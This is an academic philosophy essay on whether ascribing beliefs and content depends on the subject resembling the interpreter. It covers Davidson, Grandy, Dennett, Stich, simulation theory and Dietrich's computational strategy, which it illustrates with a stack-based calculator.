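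The word "charity" is misleading because it suggests kindness. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, a posthumous collection of his essays, distinguishes the principle from the advice to view other people's opinions with sympathy. The advice is optional, and people can follow it only once they have largely worked out what others think, which they cannot do without applying the principle.

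Davidson's reason is that a belief is the belief it is largely because of its logical relations to others, so a state with very different relations would be a different belief, or no belief at all. He does not base this on a finding that people seldom contradict themselves. If a woman believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu, she ought to believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. An interpreter who is sure that she believes this would probably be wrong to take another remark as showing that she also believes Tahiti is west of Honolulu. Davidson treats desires in the same way. Someone who seems to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has probably changed his mind along the way, or was choosing between more options than the interpreter noticed.

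The interpreter has only her own standards to go by, so she will find those standards, more or less, in everyone she manages to interpret. Davidson accepts that her method produces this agreement and that she learns nothing new about people from it.

Davidson denies that he asks anyone to play another person's part, which is how Quine had described belief reports, but his reasoning is close to Stich's. An interpreter knows the propositions she uses to describe someone else's attitudes by the role they play in her own thinking, so they have to play a similar role in his. When they do not, Stich thinks the other person may still have states that work much as beliefs do, which she has no words for, while Davidson holds that whatever differs too much is not thought. Davidson's conclusion requires a large inference from what an interpreter can describe to what exists, and anyone persuaded by Stich's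 series of people, each only slightly different from the next, has a reason not to accept it.

### The principle of humanity

Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, also from 1973, gives the interpreter a different instruction. She should ascribe, in a phrase that Wikipedia's *Richard Grandy* quotes, "the propositional attitudes one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". (Propositional attitudes are beliefs, desires and other states whose content a sentence can express.)

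The two principles can lead an interpreter to ascribe different beliefs. Suppose a visitor to a waxworks nods at a lifelike figure of an attendant and utters a sentence in a language the interpreter is still learning. She has heard the sentence only a few times, always about attendants, and she knows this figure is wax. If she only wants to ascribe true beliefs to him, she can translate the sentence as a remark about uniforms and credit him with the belief that the figure is wearing one. If she follows the principle of humanity, she will notice that the figure would have fooled her too from where he is standing, and she will ascribe to him the false belief that it is an attendant.

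The second answer is clearly better, and Davidson's mature version of charity can accommodate it. He presumes only that similar causes produce similar attitudes in interpreter and subject, and he lets other considerations override this presumption. He cares about whether the interpreter can explain a disagreement, and a mistake anybody would have made is easy to explain.

The principle of humanity is harder to apply to a subject unlike the interpreter. To interpret a bat, she has to ask what she would believe in its circumstances. If these include only the cave and the moths, her beliefs would be those of a human in the dark. If they also include the bat's ears and brain, she is asking what the bat believes, and thinking about herself no longer helps. Davidson raises the same difficulty about preferences. He finds it unintelligible to ask what he would prefer if he were someone else, because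 the answer could be either his own current preferences or the other person's.

### Dogs, missiles and surprise

In *Racionalne životinje*, a translation of his 1982 paper *Rational Animals*, Davidson argues that creatures without language have no beliefs. He starts from a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a neighbour's cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't notice, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm thinks that anyone watching would say the dog believes the cat went up the oak, and would almost certainly be right.

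Davidson points out that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and asks whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. For a person, this would be a separate question with its own answer, but for the dog it is hard to see what would count as an answer. Davidson says that the dog must think of the tree in some way, even if we say only that it believes, of that particular tree, that the cat went up it. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. He has no fixed list of the beliefs required, but he doubts that we have any idea how to find out whether a dog has enough of them.

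These considerations resemble Stich's worries about the dog and the squirrel, and Davidson admits that they show only that there probably cannot be much thought without language. An obvious objection is that people explain and predict dogs' behaviour rather well by ascribing beliefs to them. Davidson replies that a successful explanation can still be false. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain a missile's path than to say that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. He would be justified but wrong, and a better explanation is that the missile's designers had that desire. Davidson concedes that dogs behave much more like us than missiles do, and that we often have no better explanation of what they do. He therefore thinks we can go on explaining their behaviour by ascribing beliefs to them, while recognising that they have none.

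He argues in two steps that they have none. The first step is that a creature with beliefs must have the concept of belief. Suppose Davidson believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find no coin. To be surprised, he must stop believing in the coin and also notice the difference between what he believed and what is so, which involves a belief about his earlier belief. Davidson thinks that anything with a general stock of beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise.

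The second step is that only a creature with language can have the concept of belief. Having the concept means understanding that a belief can be true or false depending on how things are, whatever anyone thinks. Davidson compares reaching this understanding to judging distance. Someone fixed to one spot could tell an object's direction but not its distance, because that takes a second bearing from somewhere else. Similarly, two creatures who respond to the same object and talk to each other about it can each arrive at the idea of an objective world. Davidson admits that he does not know how to show that this is the only way to arrive at it.

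The first step is also open to question. A dog that expects food in its bowl and finds none may change its expectation and be visibly bothered without thinking about its earlier expectation. If Davidson replies that the dog is only startled, he needs to argue that every believer must be capable of surprise in his more demanding sense. The coin example doesn't show this, because it involves someone who already has the concept of belief.

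A case that Davidson takes from Donald Weiss makes the second step look doubtful too. Arthur is a kind of superdog from another planet who lives alone on Earth, watched through one-way glass. He has no language. One day he finds a shiny metal, heats it and tries to hammer it into shape, but it will not bend. He paces, sits staring ahead for fifteen minutes, then leaps up and builds a much bigger fire, and the metal bends. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and can reflect on them. It is natural to say that he is surprised, even though he has never talked to anyone.

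The thesis of Ludwig's *Triangulation Triangulated* (2011) is that being able to speak a language and interpret other speakers is both necessary and sufficient for having propositional attitudes. The resemblance required on this view is demanding, since only a system that can interpret others can have propositional attitudes.

### What a thinking machine would need

In his 1990 essay *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson reasons that people could in principle build an object that thinks, because a person is a physical object. He did not care whether such an object had parents or what it was made of. He writes that if he discovered that Dennett was made of silicon chips, he would not change his mind about Dennett's feelings or intentions.

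He did care how much else the machine could do. We say that computers play chess, but Davidson thinks this is a metaphor. To play chess, one has to want to win, or at least understand what winning is. That takes a general idea of winning, which in turn takes some idea of rules and of games. In another of his examples, a traveller consults a computer and learns that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesday mornings. The computer does not know this, since it has no idea what flights are, where to find Turin or what kind of thing a Tuesday is. (A present-day language model can say a good deal about all three.)

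Davidson allows that something in the airline's computer represents the departure time, and denies only that we can interpret the computer as having that information. This distinction narrows his disagreement with people who interpret machines professionally. An engineer who says that a register represents the number 7 is not attributing a belief about 7 to the machine, so Davidson's demand for shared rationality does not apply to her claim.

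Knowing the machine's program would not be enough to find out what it thinks. A program specifies the form of symbols but not what they refer to. Davidson adds that mental and physical descriptions can apply to the same events but classify them differently. He imagines counting sheep to fall asleep, with a few goats in the line, and being too drowsy to remember the words "sheep" and "goat". He could still list the goats as animals 3, 9, 10 and 11, but he could not state the general law that goats have horns. A scientist with only physical descriptions would be in the same position with beliefs.

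So the interpreter has to treat the machine as she would a foreign speaker. In another essay, *Turing's Test*, Davidson considers what evidence she would need. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and try to tell which was which. Davidson simplifies the test by removing the person and asking whether the remaining object thinks. If its answers are in good English and make sense, some thought must have gone into them, but it may have been the programmer's. The interrogator cannot see how the object's words connect with anything in the world, so she cannot tell whether it means anything by them. Davidson would bring the object into the open, where she could watch it respond to things she can also see.

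Even this might not be enough, because what a speaker means depends partly on his past. Davidson describes a man who learned the word "dog" from creatures that looked exactly like dogs but were not. The man now says "That's a dog" whenever other people would, but his word applies to the lookalikes, so he is mistaken when he says it of a real dog. A computer programmed to say "That's a dog" would be worse off, since it might never have encountered either dogs or lookalikes.

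Davidson concludes that an artefact can think only if a human interpreter can understand it, and that this requires the artefact to resemble a person physically in important ways and to have the right sort of history. The physical requirement is weaker than it sounds. Davidson grants that blind people perceive the same things as sighted people, and says he does not know how much like a person the object must be. The interpreter needs to find out which things in the world the object is responding to. A similar body makes this easier, but instruments could also do it, just as some knowledge of optics was enough to interpret the creatures with bees' eyes.

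Davidson's requirement of a history, on the other hand, is so strict that even an exact physical copy of a person can fail it. He supposes that lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of him, which seems to recognise his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. He thinks the copy would have no thoughts, because it has never had any contact with the things its words seem to be about. Stich also used physical duplicates to show that content depends on more than what is inside the head, but unlike Davidson he went on to argue that psychologists should do without content.

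### Dennett's ideal of rationality

Dennett's interpreter can ignore the subject's inner workings and need not ask what she would do in its place. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, quotes Dennett's account of three ways to predict a chess-playing computer's next move. From the physical stance, one traces the physical effects of the input through the machine until it prints an answer, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, one predicts the move from the computer's program, assuming that the machine will not break down. From the intentional stance, one works out a good move, given the information the computer has about the game, and assumes that it will make that move.

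The third method requires rough principles for predicting what a rational system would do. The system has the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, needs and past, and the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and the practical means of meeting them. It then does whatever would be rational given those beliefs and desires. Dennett uses the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour one can usefully predict in this way.

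An interpreter with a modest grasp of chess can predict that a chess computer will not give up its queen for nothing, but she will not predict a brilliant sacrifice whose point she cannot see. Her success depends on what she knows about good chess and need not depend on her own habits as a player. If she always panics when her king is in check, she has no reason to expect the computer to do the same.

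How the system works inside does not matter either. Dennett describes two robots designed to behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's, while Sally uses a different computational strategy, so Sally's delays and errors may not match Mary's. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs and desires, because ascribing these to each of them predicts the same actions.

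We can reliably predict when a thermostat will turn on the boiler by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder. This is a harder case for Dennett, who is willing to count as a believer anything whose behaviour can be predicted well in this way. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that Dennett should not include thermostats. He proposes a "unity condition", on which talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A cat may wait by a hole, dig at it, or go round to the other side of the shed, and it is hard to say what these actions have in common without mentioning that the cat wants a mouse. A thermostat always works through the same simple mechanism, so a description of the mechanism already covers every case. Bennett's condition therefore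 excludes the thermostat without comparing it to a human being.

### Stich's objection about irrational people

An ideally rational system has no contradictory beliefs and believes everything that follows from its beliefs, but people do not meet this standard. Stich describes an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. He may have made a mistake in a hand calculation, or forgotten about a nearby asteroid that he could see through the window. Both explanations are ordinary, but neither makes sense if we ascribe to him only the beliefs that an ideally rational astronaut would have. Desires can also fall short of ideal rationality. A man who knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives may still want a bar.

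Dennett sometimes held that apparent irrationality is a sign that the interpretation has gone wrong. The interpreter should first suspect that the subject missed some information or wants something unexpected. If neither explains the behavior, she may have to stop attributing beliefs and desires and fall back on the design stance. Stich thinks that people do not do this. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change for a quarter, he supposes that the boy is bad at sums, not that the boy believes quarters are worth 23 cents or is cheating him.

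Stich uses two factory workers to show that some mistakes are harder to accept than others. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to halt an operation that leads to an explosion. His data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a danger sign, but he has an excellent excuse, because nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved the necessary theorem six months later. Otto's job is to memorise a few rules, including one to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. He cannot excuse himself by saying that he knew the rule and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Stich says that we can readily imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's, and that we hesitate to ascribe beliefs only when we cannot imagine making the mistake ourselves. He concludes that we measure people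 against ourselves when we ascribe content, which he calls "Protagorean parochialism".

But an interpreter can also tell Oscar from Otto by how hard their inferences are, since Oscar would have had to prove a difficult theorem, while Otto had to take one obvious step. A teacher who has always found arithmetic effortless can still learn from experience which sums nine-year-olds get wrong, and she will have no trouble understanding the boy at the lemonade stand. Stich's examples show that an interpreter needs a realistic idea of how people reason, but not that she has to get it by consulting herself.

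Dennett considered a concession roughly like this, which would let interpreters ascribe less than perfect rationality. He was unenthusiastic at first, comparing it to a new rule of chess that would still count a game as legal if it contained no more than a certain number of illegal moves. In 1980 he replied to Stich that when an interpreter is considering two contradictory beliefs, all the evidence for ascribing one is the best sort of evidence against ascribing the other. This is persuasive for flat contradictions, but it does not address the case of the astronaut who forgot about the asteroid. Soon afterwards Dennett agreed that people use a good deal of empirical knowledge about one another's beliefs and desires, but he insisted that it is "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework".

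Stich objects that nobody knows what this framework is. It is unclear, for example, whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right, that there is food there, or only that something pleasant will end up in its mouth if it flicks its tongue. All three beliefs would lead the frog to do the same sensible thing, so knowing that it is behaving rationally will not help an interpreter choose among them. Dennett's ideal is therefore not enough for ascribing a definite content to a subject like this.

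Dennett also granted, awkwardly for his view, that our confidence in people as believers and moral agents would suffer if some of them turned out to be organic puppets that Martians controlled remotely. The puppets would be just as predictable from the intentional stance as anyone else, so they would still be intentional systems. If we would still refuse to call them believers, as both philosophers expect, then what goes on inside a system matters, but it doesn't follow that it has to resemble what goes on inside us.

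### Using one's own mind as a model

Simulation theorists think we understand other minds by using our own to simulate them. Stich and Nichols (1995) distinguish several versions of this idea in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, and these versions have different implications for subjects unlike the interpreter.

On the version of simulation theory that Alvin Goldman defends, the interpreter takes her own decision-making system "off-line", disconnecting it from action. She feeds it pretend beliefs and desires that match the subject's, lets it reach a decision, and predicts that the subject will do the same. She does not have to share his beliefs or desires, but his decision-making system must work like hers, because she has no other model of it.

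Robert Gordon describes simulation as imaginative identification with the other person, and treats the off-line mechanism as only a plausible hypothesis about how it works. Stich and Nichols are not sure what he means by identification. He is plainly wrong if he means that conscious imagery accompanies every prediction, and nobody would disagree if he means only some predictions. Until Gordon says what identification consists in, it is also hard to say how much a subject could differ from an interpreter before she could no longer identify with him.

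The psychologist Paul Harris gives a more modest example. Someone asks you to predict which sentences other English speakers judged grammatical. You notice whether each sentence sounds right to you and assume it sounded the same to them. You will usually be correct, and it would be strange to suppose that your brain stores a second copy of English grammar just for predicting other people. Stich and Nichols accept this account entirely, and would predict their wives' answers to "Who was the third President of the United States?" in the same way. But the method works only where the two people already agree, so the interpreter needs to know when to stop using it.

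Stich and Nichols also describe a version in which only the subject's reasoning has to match. Sven believes that all Italians like pasta and has just learned that Maria is Italian. An interpreter who thinks that many Italians dislike pasta can still feed Sven's two beliefs into her own reasoning, get the result that Maria likes pasta, and ascribe that conclusion to Sven. Stich and Nichols are undecided about whether people really do this or use a tacit theory of how others reason. The two methods would give different predictions about unusual subjects such as Dave8, the man in Stich's series who can no longer put two beliefs together. An interpreter who simulated him would predict that he will take his umbrella, while one with a theory of his breakdown would predict that he will not.

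Goldman argues that simulation is the simpler hypothesis. A driver who has not yet heard which restaurant her friends have chosen can plan a route to each, and Goldman says she does this by giving her decision-making system a pretend goal. If people need that ability anyway, simulation theorists can use it to explain predictions about others without adding anything new. Stich and Nichols reply that Goldman is assuming what he needs to prove. The driver may be using a theory to predict what she would do, or just working out the best route, as an engineer works out the best way to build a bridge.

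Goldman also appeals to an anecdote about an autistic young man whose mother, while baking, told him that she had no cloves and asked him to go out and get some. He returned with a bag of women's clothes. Goldman thinks the young man understood wanting perfectly well but failed to put himself in his mother's place and so didn't see that she could hardly want clothes at that moment. Stich and Nichols point out that she never mentioned wanting anything, and that he may just have done what he thought she had asked. The anecdote contains too little detail to rule out either reading.

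### When people predict others wrongly

Simulation theorists and their opponents agree on a way to test their views. If people predict behaviour by applying a theory of psychology, gaps in the theory should lead to mistakes. If they simulate, their ignorance of psychology should not matter, because they use their own minds to make the prediction instead of a theory about minds. Stich and Nichols call predictions "cognitively penetrable" if they depend on a theory in this way, and not if they come from simulation.

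Their first piece of evidence concerns experiments by Lee Ross and his colleagues. Participants took a short test that seemed to show they were unusually good or bad at some task. About an hour later, the experimenters explained that the results were bogus. When they later asked the participants how well they would do at the task, the participants still expected to do well or badly in line with those results. Stich and Nichols described this procedure to students who did not know the outcome and asked them what the participants would say. The students were wrong more often than not. Yet they would presumably have responded as the participants did, so a good simulation should have given them the right answer.

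Harris answers that the students simulated with the wrong inputs. The participants had believed their scores for an hour before learning the truth, while the students heard about the scores and the deception in a single account and could discount the scores at once. Stich and Nichols then ran an informal test, which they do not present as a proper experiment. They told a handful of students the story in two stages, and most of them still got it wrong.

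They put more weight on a 1973 study by Günter Bierbrauer. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and many went to the maximum. Bierbrauer showed observers a word-for-word re-enactment of a session in which the participant went to the maximum, then asked them to predict how other participants would behave. The observers greatly underestimated how many would obey, even when they had played the participant's part themselves in a vivid re-enactment.

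On the theory view, these observers went wrong because everyday psychology underestimates how strongly situations affect people. A simulation theorist can reply that someone acting in a re-enactment knows that nobody is getting hurt and is under no real pressure to obey, so her pretend inputs are still wrong. This seems a fair point about Bierbrauer's study, but it cannot explain every wrong prediction, because pretend inputs always differ from real ones in some respect. Stich and Nichols therefore ask simulation theorists to say in advance which differences matter, and to explain why our predictions are usually right if the inputs are never exactly right.

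Whichever side is correct, Bierbrauer's observers had about as much in common with the people they were predicting as an interpreter could have. They were also human, and many of them might have obeyed too. They may have used themselves as a guide and predicted wrongly because they had too flattering an idea of what they would do. An interpreter who uses herself as a guide has to know what she is like, and a stranger who had read Milgram's results would predict better here.

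Stich thinks that we ascribe beliefs by comparing people with ourselves, which is compatible with his being a leading critic of simulation. He takes the comparison to be part of what a belief report means, whereas off-line simulation is a proposal about how we use someone's beliefs and desires to predict what he will do. An interpreter could use a theory to predict that the night watchman will throw the green lever and still rely on her own concept of red when she says what he believes about it.

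## Dietrich's case that explanation alone licenses content

Dietrich took the way engineers describe calculators as a model for psychology. Engineers say which numbers a pocket calculator is holding, and they can check whether they are right, even though the calculator makes no decisions for them to simulate and it is hard to say what it ought rationally to believe.

Dietrich holds that interpreters ascribe whatever contents explain which function a system computes and how it does so. He calls this the computational strategy and thinks it works however little the system resembles the interpreter.

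### The computational strategy

The interpreter starts with a physical system, S, and proposes a function, F, that S computes. F describes the whole system, so it gives a rough account of what S is doing. She then has to explain how S computes F, and Dietrich sets three conditions for this explanation to succeed.

She must analyse F into a sequence of simpler functions, which he writes as F = gₙ ∘ … ∘ g₁. The symbol ∘ means that the output of the function on its right becomes the input of the function on its left, so g₁ comes first. Suppose S doubles a number and then adds 1, turning 3 into 7 and 5 into 11. Then g₁ is doubling, g₂ is adding 1, and F = g₂ ∘ g₁.

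S must also pass through physical states that match these steps. If it starts from 3, one state has to correspond to 3, a later one to 6 and the final one to 7. The middle state is both the output of g₁ and the input of g₂.

Finally, the interpreter must already understand each of the simpler functions, or she would be explaining one thing she doesn't understand using several others she doesn't understand.

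An interpretation function, I, specifies exactly which number matches each state of S. If S passes through the states s₁, s₂ and s₃, then I(s₁) = 3, I(s₂) = 6 and I(s₃) = 7. Whenever the physical process takes S from s₁ to s₂, g₁ must take I(s₁) to I(s₂). The interpreter can then describe S either as a physical object that changes state or as what computer scientists call a virtual machine, which in this case does arithmetic.

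To say that I(s₂) is 6 is to say that s₂ represents 6, so anyone who uses an interpretation function is ascribing content. On Stich's analysis, a belief report relates the subject's state to a state the interpreter might be in, whereas Dietrich's function relates the subject's state to a number, without reference to the interpreter's own states.

The interpreter cannot assign these contents one at a time. Dietrich quotes the philosopher Robert Cummins, who says that a single numeral in a cipher could stand for anything, but the interpreter has to find a rule that turns the whole string into a coherent message. Similarly, she can read s₂ as 6 only as part of an interpretation that makes sense of what S does before and after.

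In *Computationalism*, Dietrich (1990) adds a further condition, which he calls productivity. He describes two devices that output the product of two numbers. One uses repeated addition, adding four sevens for 4 × 7. The other looks up the answer in a stored table of products. Dietrich counts only the first as a multiplier, because somebody had to work out the products before building the table. He concedes that if the two devices handled the same numbers in the same time, gave off the same heat and could not be opened, it would be reasonable to say that both multiply.

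Under the computational strategy, the interpreter looks for evidence about the device, such as whether it takes longer with larger numbers. She could easily go wrong here if she relied on how she multiplies herself. Most adults know that 4 × 7 is 28 without adding anything up, so the table would seem the natural guess.

Dietrich says that finding F or its parts takes creative problem solving, and that nobody has an adequate theory of how people come to see a system as computing one function instead of another. An interpreter might therefore get her first idea by imagining herself in the system's place. Dietrich claims only that she does not need this comparison to justify the content she ascribes.

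### The calculator and the stack

Dietrich's main example is a calculator that can add, subtract, multiply and divide but has a new internal design. The task is to work out the design from what the calculator does.

When someone enters "2 + 2", the display just repeats the last 2. When she enters "2 2 +", it shows 4. Apparently the operation has to come last. She then tries "1 2 3 4 +", expecting 10, and gets 7, as though the calculator had kept only the last two numbers. "1 2 + 3 4 +" gives first 3 and then 7. But "1 2 + 3 + 4 +" gives 10, so the result of one addition can somehow be used in the next.

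Dietrich proposes that the calculator stores its numbers in a stack. Items go on and come off a stack only at the top, as with a pile of dinner plates. Computer scientists call putting an item on "pushing" and taking one off "popping". On this hypothesis, the calculator pushes each number onto the stack as it comes in. When it receives "+", it pops the top two numbers, adds them and pushes the result. The display shows whatever is on top.

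With the top of the stack written on the left, "1 2 3 4" produces (1), (2 1), (3 2 1) and (4 3 2 1). The "+" then replaces the 4 and the 3 with their sum, leaving (7 2 1), and the display shows 7. The sequence that gives 10 works like this:

| Input | Stack afterwards | Display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1) | 1 |
| 2 | (2 1) | 2 |
| + | (3) | 3 |
| 3 | (3 3) | 3 |
| + | (6) | 6 |
| 4 | (4 6) | 4 |
| + | (10) | 10 |

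Just before the last "+", the interpreter says that the calculator is holding a 6 underneath the 4. She cannot see the 6, but she ascribes it because it explains why the next result is 10, and a 5 or a 7 would not. This is what Dietrich means when he says that explanatory pressures license some contents and not others.

Before introducing the stack, Dietrich says that the calculator "forgets" a result if more than one number comes after it. This is a slip, because a stack keeps the earlier result lower down. None of his inputs shows which description is right, because a calculator that holds only two numbers, and drops the older one when a third arrives, would give the same answers as one with a stack.

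The interpreter can distinguish the two by entering "1 2 + 3 4 + +", with a second "+" at the end. This further test is not in Dietrich's paper.

| Input | Stack | Room for only two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1) | (1) |
| 2 | (2 1) | (2 1) |
| + | (3) | (3) |
| 3 | (3 3) | (3 3) |
| 4 | (4 3 3) | (4 3) |
| + | (7 3) | (7) |
| + | (10) | nothing left to add to 7 |

If the calculator uses a stack, the display must end at 10. A final 10 would show that something in the calculator still stood for the earlier 3 while the display read 7. The interpreter can find this out by pressing keys, and asking what she would have remembered in the calculator's place would not help her.

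Although the design of Dietrich's calculator is new, the interpreter relies on already knowing its purpose, which she cannot learn from the keys. Dietrich admits that he assumed from the start that the calculator adds. He could have taken its interesting function to be the one that turns "2 + 2" into nothing, but he chose addition because people in our culture use calculators to add. Living among calculator makers makes it easier to know what they want, but a visitor could also learn this by asking, so the interpreter's advantage comes more from information than from resemblance.

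### Errors in a telephone and a parser

Dietrich next argues that nobody can recognise a computational error without interpreting the system. A telephone receiver turns electrical signals into sound waves. An observer could describe this entirely in physical terms, as a function from patterns in the current to patterns in the air. Suppose a faulty receiver produces the sound "goodbye" whenever it receives the signal for "hello". In the physical description, this is one more regularity. It counts as an error only for someone who takes the current to represent what a speaker said.

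An engineer could also discover the fault by comparing the receiver with the manufacturer's specification. Dietrich answers that this works only for artefacts, since our eyes have no such specification. Scientists who study vision have to interpret activity in nerve cells as representing edges, shadows or patches of colour before they can say that the visual system has made a mistake.

This argument is weaker than the one about the calculator. Recognising an error requires a standard for how the system ought to behave, but that standard need not involve content. A cardiologist can tell that a heart is beating badly without supposing that heartbeats represent anything. Dietrich may still be right about vision, where a mistake means getting something wrong about the scene.

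His other example of an error comes from two colleagues who were testing a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. The parser went wrong on "The best ingredients for pizza are ground beef and onions." They discovered that it was treating "beef" as a form of the verb "to be". Dietrich says ascribing this content to the parser was crucial to finding and repairing the fault.

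The content is bizarre, and presumably neither colleague had ever been tempted to think of "beef" as a verb. Stich can account for what they did, because they could have imagined a speaker who sincerely said that "beef" is a form of "to be". But they arrived at this sentence from their knowledge of the program's output and of what would explain it. Even if Stich is right about what the report means, the programmers had a reason to accept it that did not depend on how similar the parser was to them.

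### Numerals and numbers

Dietrich also points out that computer scientists have a field, denotational semantics, for saying what the expressions of a programming language stand for. He divides the interpretation function for a computer into two stages. First, the machine's engineers establish how its physical states correspond to instructions in a programming language. Denotational semantics then relates the expressions of that language to numbers, truth values and other abstract objects.

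Scott and Strachey (1971), in *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages*, introduce the idea with binary numerals. A numeral is a mark or string of marks, such as "111", while a number is what the string stands for. They define a function V from numerals to numbers with four rules:

- V("0") = 0
- V("1") = 1
- V(any numeral followed by "0") = 2 × V(that numeral)
- V(any numeral followed by "1") = 2 × V(that numeral) + 1

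To find the value of "111", one starts with its first digit. V("1") is 1, so V("11") is 2 × 1 + 1, or 3, and V("111") is 2 × 3 + 1, or 7. Leading zeros don't change the value, so the byte 00000111 is also 7. The rules don't mention the person applying them, and two people who follow them correctly will always agree. This is a good answer to Stich's complaint that ascriptions of content are vague and vary with the observer, at least for this kind of content.

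The rules also let us ask whether a method of calculation is correct. Schoolchildren add by working through columns of digits and carrying, and a machine can do the same without interpreting the digits. Scott and Strachey observe that asking whether such a method is right makes no sense until somebody has said which numbers the numerals stand for. Once V is defined, one can prove that the method always produces a numeral that stands for the sum of the two numbers.

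They grant, however, that someone who confused numerals with numbers would get the same answers as someone who distinguished them. A theorist who described the calculator only as rearranging marks could therefore predict every display. But she could not explain why rearranging these marks reliably gives the right change in a shop.

Denotational semantics is weaker evidence that explanatory pressure can reveal what an unfamiliar system represents. Scott and Strachey already knew what binary numerals meant, and they say this understanding guided them in writing the rules. The designers of a programming language decide what its expressions will stand for, but nobody has decided what the states of a brain stand for.

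### Smith on what makes something a computer

Dietrich's closest ally was the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith. In *Linguistic and Computational Semantics*, Smith (1982) identified computers as the devices we understand "by deploying our linguistic faculties". For example, we take parts of a calculator to stand for numbers, and we explain how it works by saying that one part divides and another represents the sum.

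Smith's lecture notes *The Computational Claim on Mind* (1984) illustrate this with a joke about Silicon Valley. He invites people to see a computer he has built in his garage, which "calculates oriental trajectories". It is a car, and he drives it off into the sunrise. His guests object that this is not a computer, though the car follows rules as reliably as any computer does. Smith thinks this is because we explain a car by forces, torques and burning gases, without taking any of its parts to stand for something else. If the car has electronic fuel injection, we do explain that circuit by saying that certain voltages represent the throttle opening and the load pressure, and Smith treats it as a borderline case.

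Smith's account helps with a problem that Dietrich left open. Anything that changes state computes some function in the mathematical sense. One could therefore say that a stone and the water it is lowered into compute Archimedes's principle, or that a cyclist pumping up a tyre is part of a system that computes the ideal gas law. Dietrich thought such descriptions were wrong but was not sure that anyone had a good way to rule them out, so he kept to clear cases. Smith can say that we explain the rising water without taking it to represent anything.

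But Smith also makes two points that cause difficulties for Dietrich. Smith grants that people can generally explain what a computer does without ascribing content to it from outside. Dietrich has to maintain that such an explanation leaves something out, and he does. He thinks we could never have built a computer or corrected a program without ascribing content.

Smith also warns against using "interpret" too broadly. When we "interpret" a steering wheel as a mechanism for turning corners, we only assign it a purpose. Smith wants to reserve the word for something more like the relation between a piece of language and the situation it is about. If every way of making sense of a thing counted as interpreting it, "computational" would mean only "intelligible to human beings".

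Dietrich says that his calculator contains a stack and that it adds, and he counts both statements as ascribing content. On Smith's stricter usage, calling something a stack describes how its parts are organised. Pushing and popping work the same way whether the items are numbers, letters or meaningless marks. Only the claim that an item stands for 3 clearly ascribes content, so Dietrich's explanation depends on content somewhat less than he suggests.

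### McCarthy's earlier case

Ten years before Dietrich, the computer scientist John McCarthy had argued on different grounds that it can be right to ascribe beliefs to machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he proposes that such an ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone to understand, predict or repair the machine.

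McCarthy gives several reasons to ascribe beliefs to a program even when someone has a complete listing of it. She usually cannot observe the program's current state, and what she does know about it may be easiest to express as a belief. Simulating the program on another computer might be a billion times too slow. And a programmer can often diagnose a fault as a false belief, then examine the program only closely enough to find out how it represents that belief and where the belief came from. Dietrich's colleagues took much the same approach with "beef".

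He gave an example from his own house. The upstairs had become too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Each hypothesis would have led the plumber to check a different part of the system.

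McCarthy's test for a good ascription is closer to Dennett's than to Dietrich's. He wants the ascribed beliefs to be reasonably consistent, to include some of their own obvious consequences, and to change sensibly in response to new information. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. He also prefers to ascribe the fewest beliefs that account for its behaviour, so he ascribes none to a stone. In his view, an ascription is good if it agrees with our ideas of what the machine would believe.

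Stich might ask where "our ideas" come from if not from our own case. But McCarthy's criteria do not mention human beings, and he thinks it makes no difference that a thermostat lacks our concepts. When he says that the thermostat believes the room is too cold, he adds that the sentence's internal structure belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

McCarthy did expect some resemblance between intelligent beings. He thought the problems people face largely determine how human intellect is organised, so a Martian or a machine would need similar structures to solve similar problems. He considered human motives more accidental and doubted that Martians would share them. If he is right, an interpreter will often find that her subject resembles her, but she will discover the resemblance by interpreting the subject and need not assume it beforehand.

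### The argument about resemblance

Dietrich's case against a requirement of resemblance comes to this:

1. To explain a capacity computationally, an interpreter must say which function the system computes and by what steps.
2. To say this, she must take some of the system's states to represent the function's inputs, outputs and intermediate values.
3. If the explanation succeeds, she is justified in ascribing the contents it uses.
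4. She can construct and test such an explanation without resembling the system.
5. Therefore she can be justified in ascribing content to a system that she does not resemble.
6. Psychologists can explain human capacities computationally.
7. Therefore psychologists can be justified in ascribing content to people without comparing those people with themselves.

Stich would resist the second premise, since his syntactic theory makes no use of content. Someone could describe the calculator in the same way, with a rule that "+" replaces the marks "4" and "3" with the mark "7". Dietrich can answer that this person would not be saying that the calculator adds. This is true, but it follows from what he means by a computational explanation, so it doesn't show that psychologists need such explanations.

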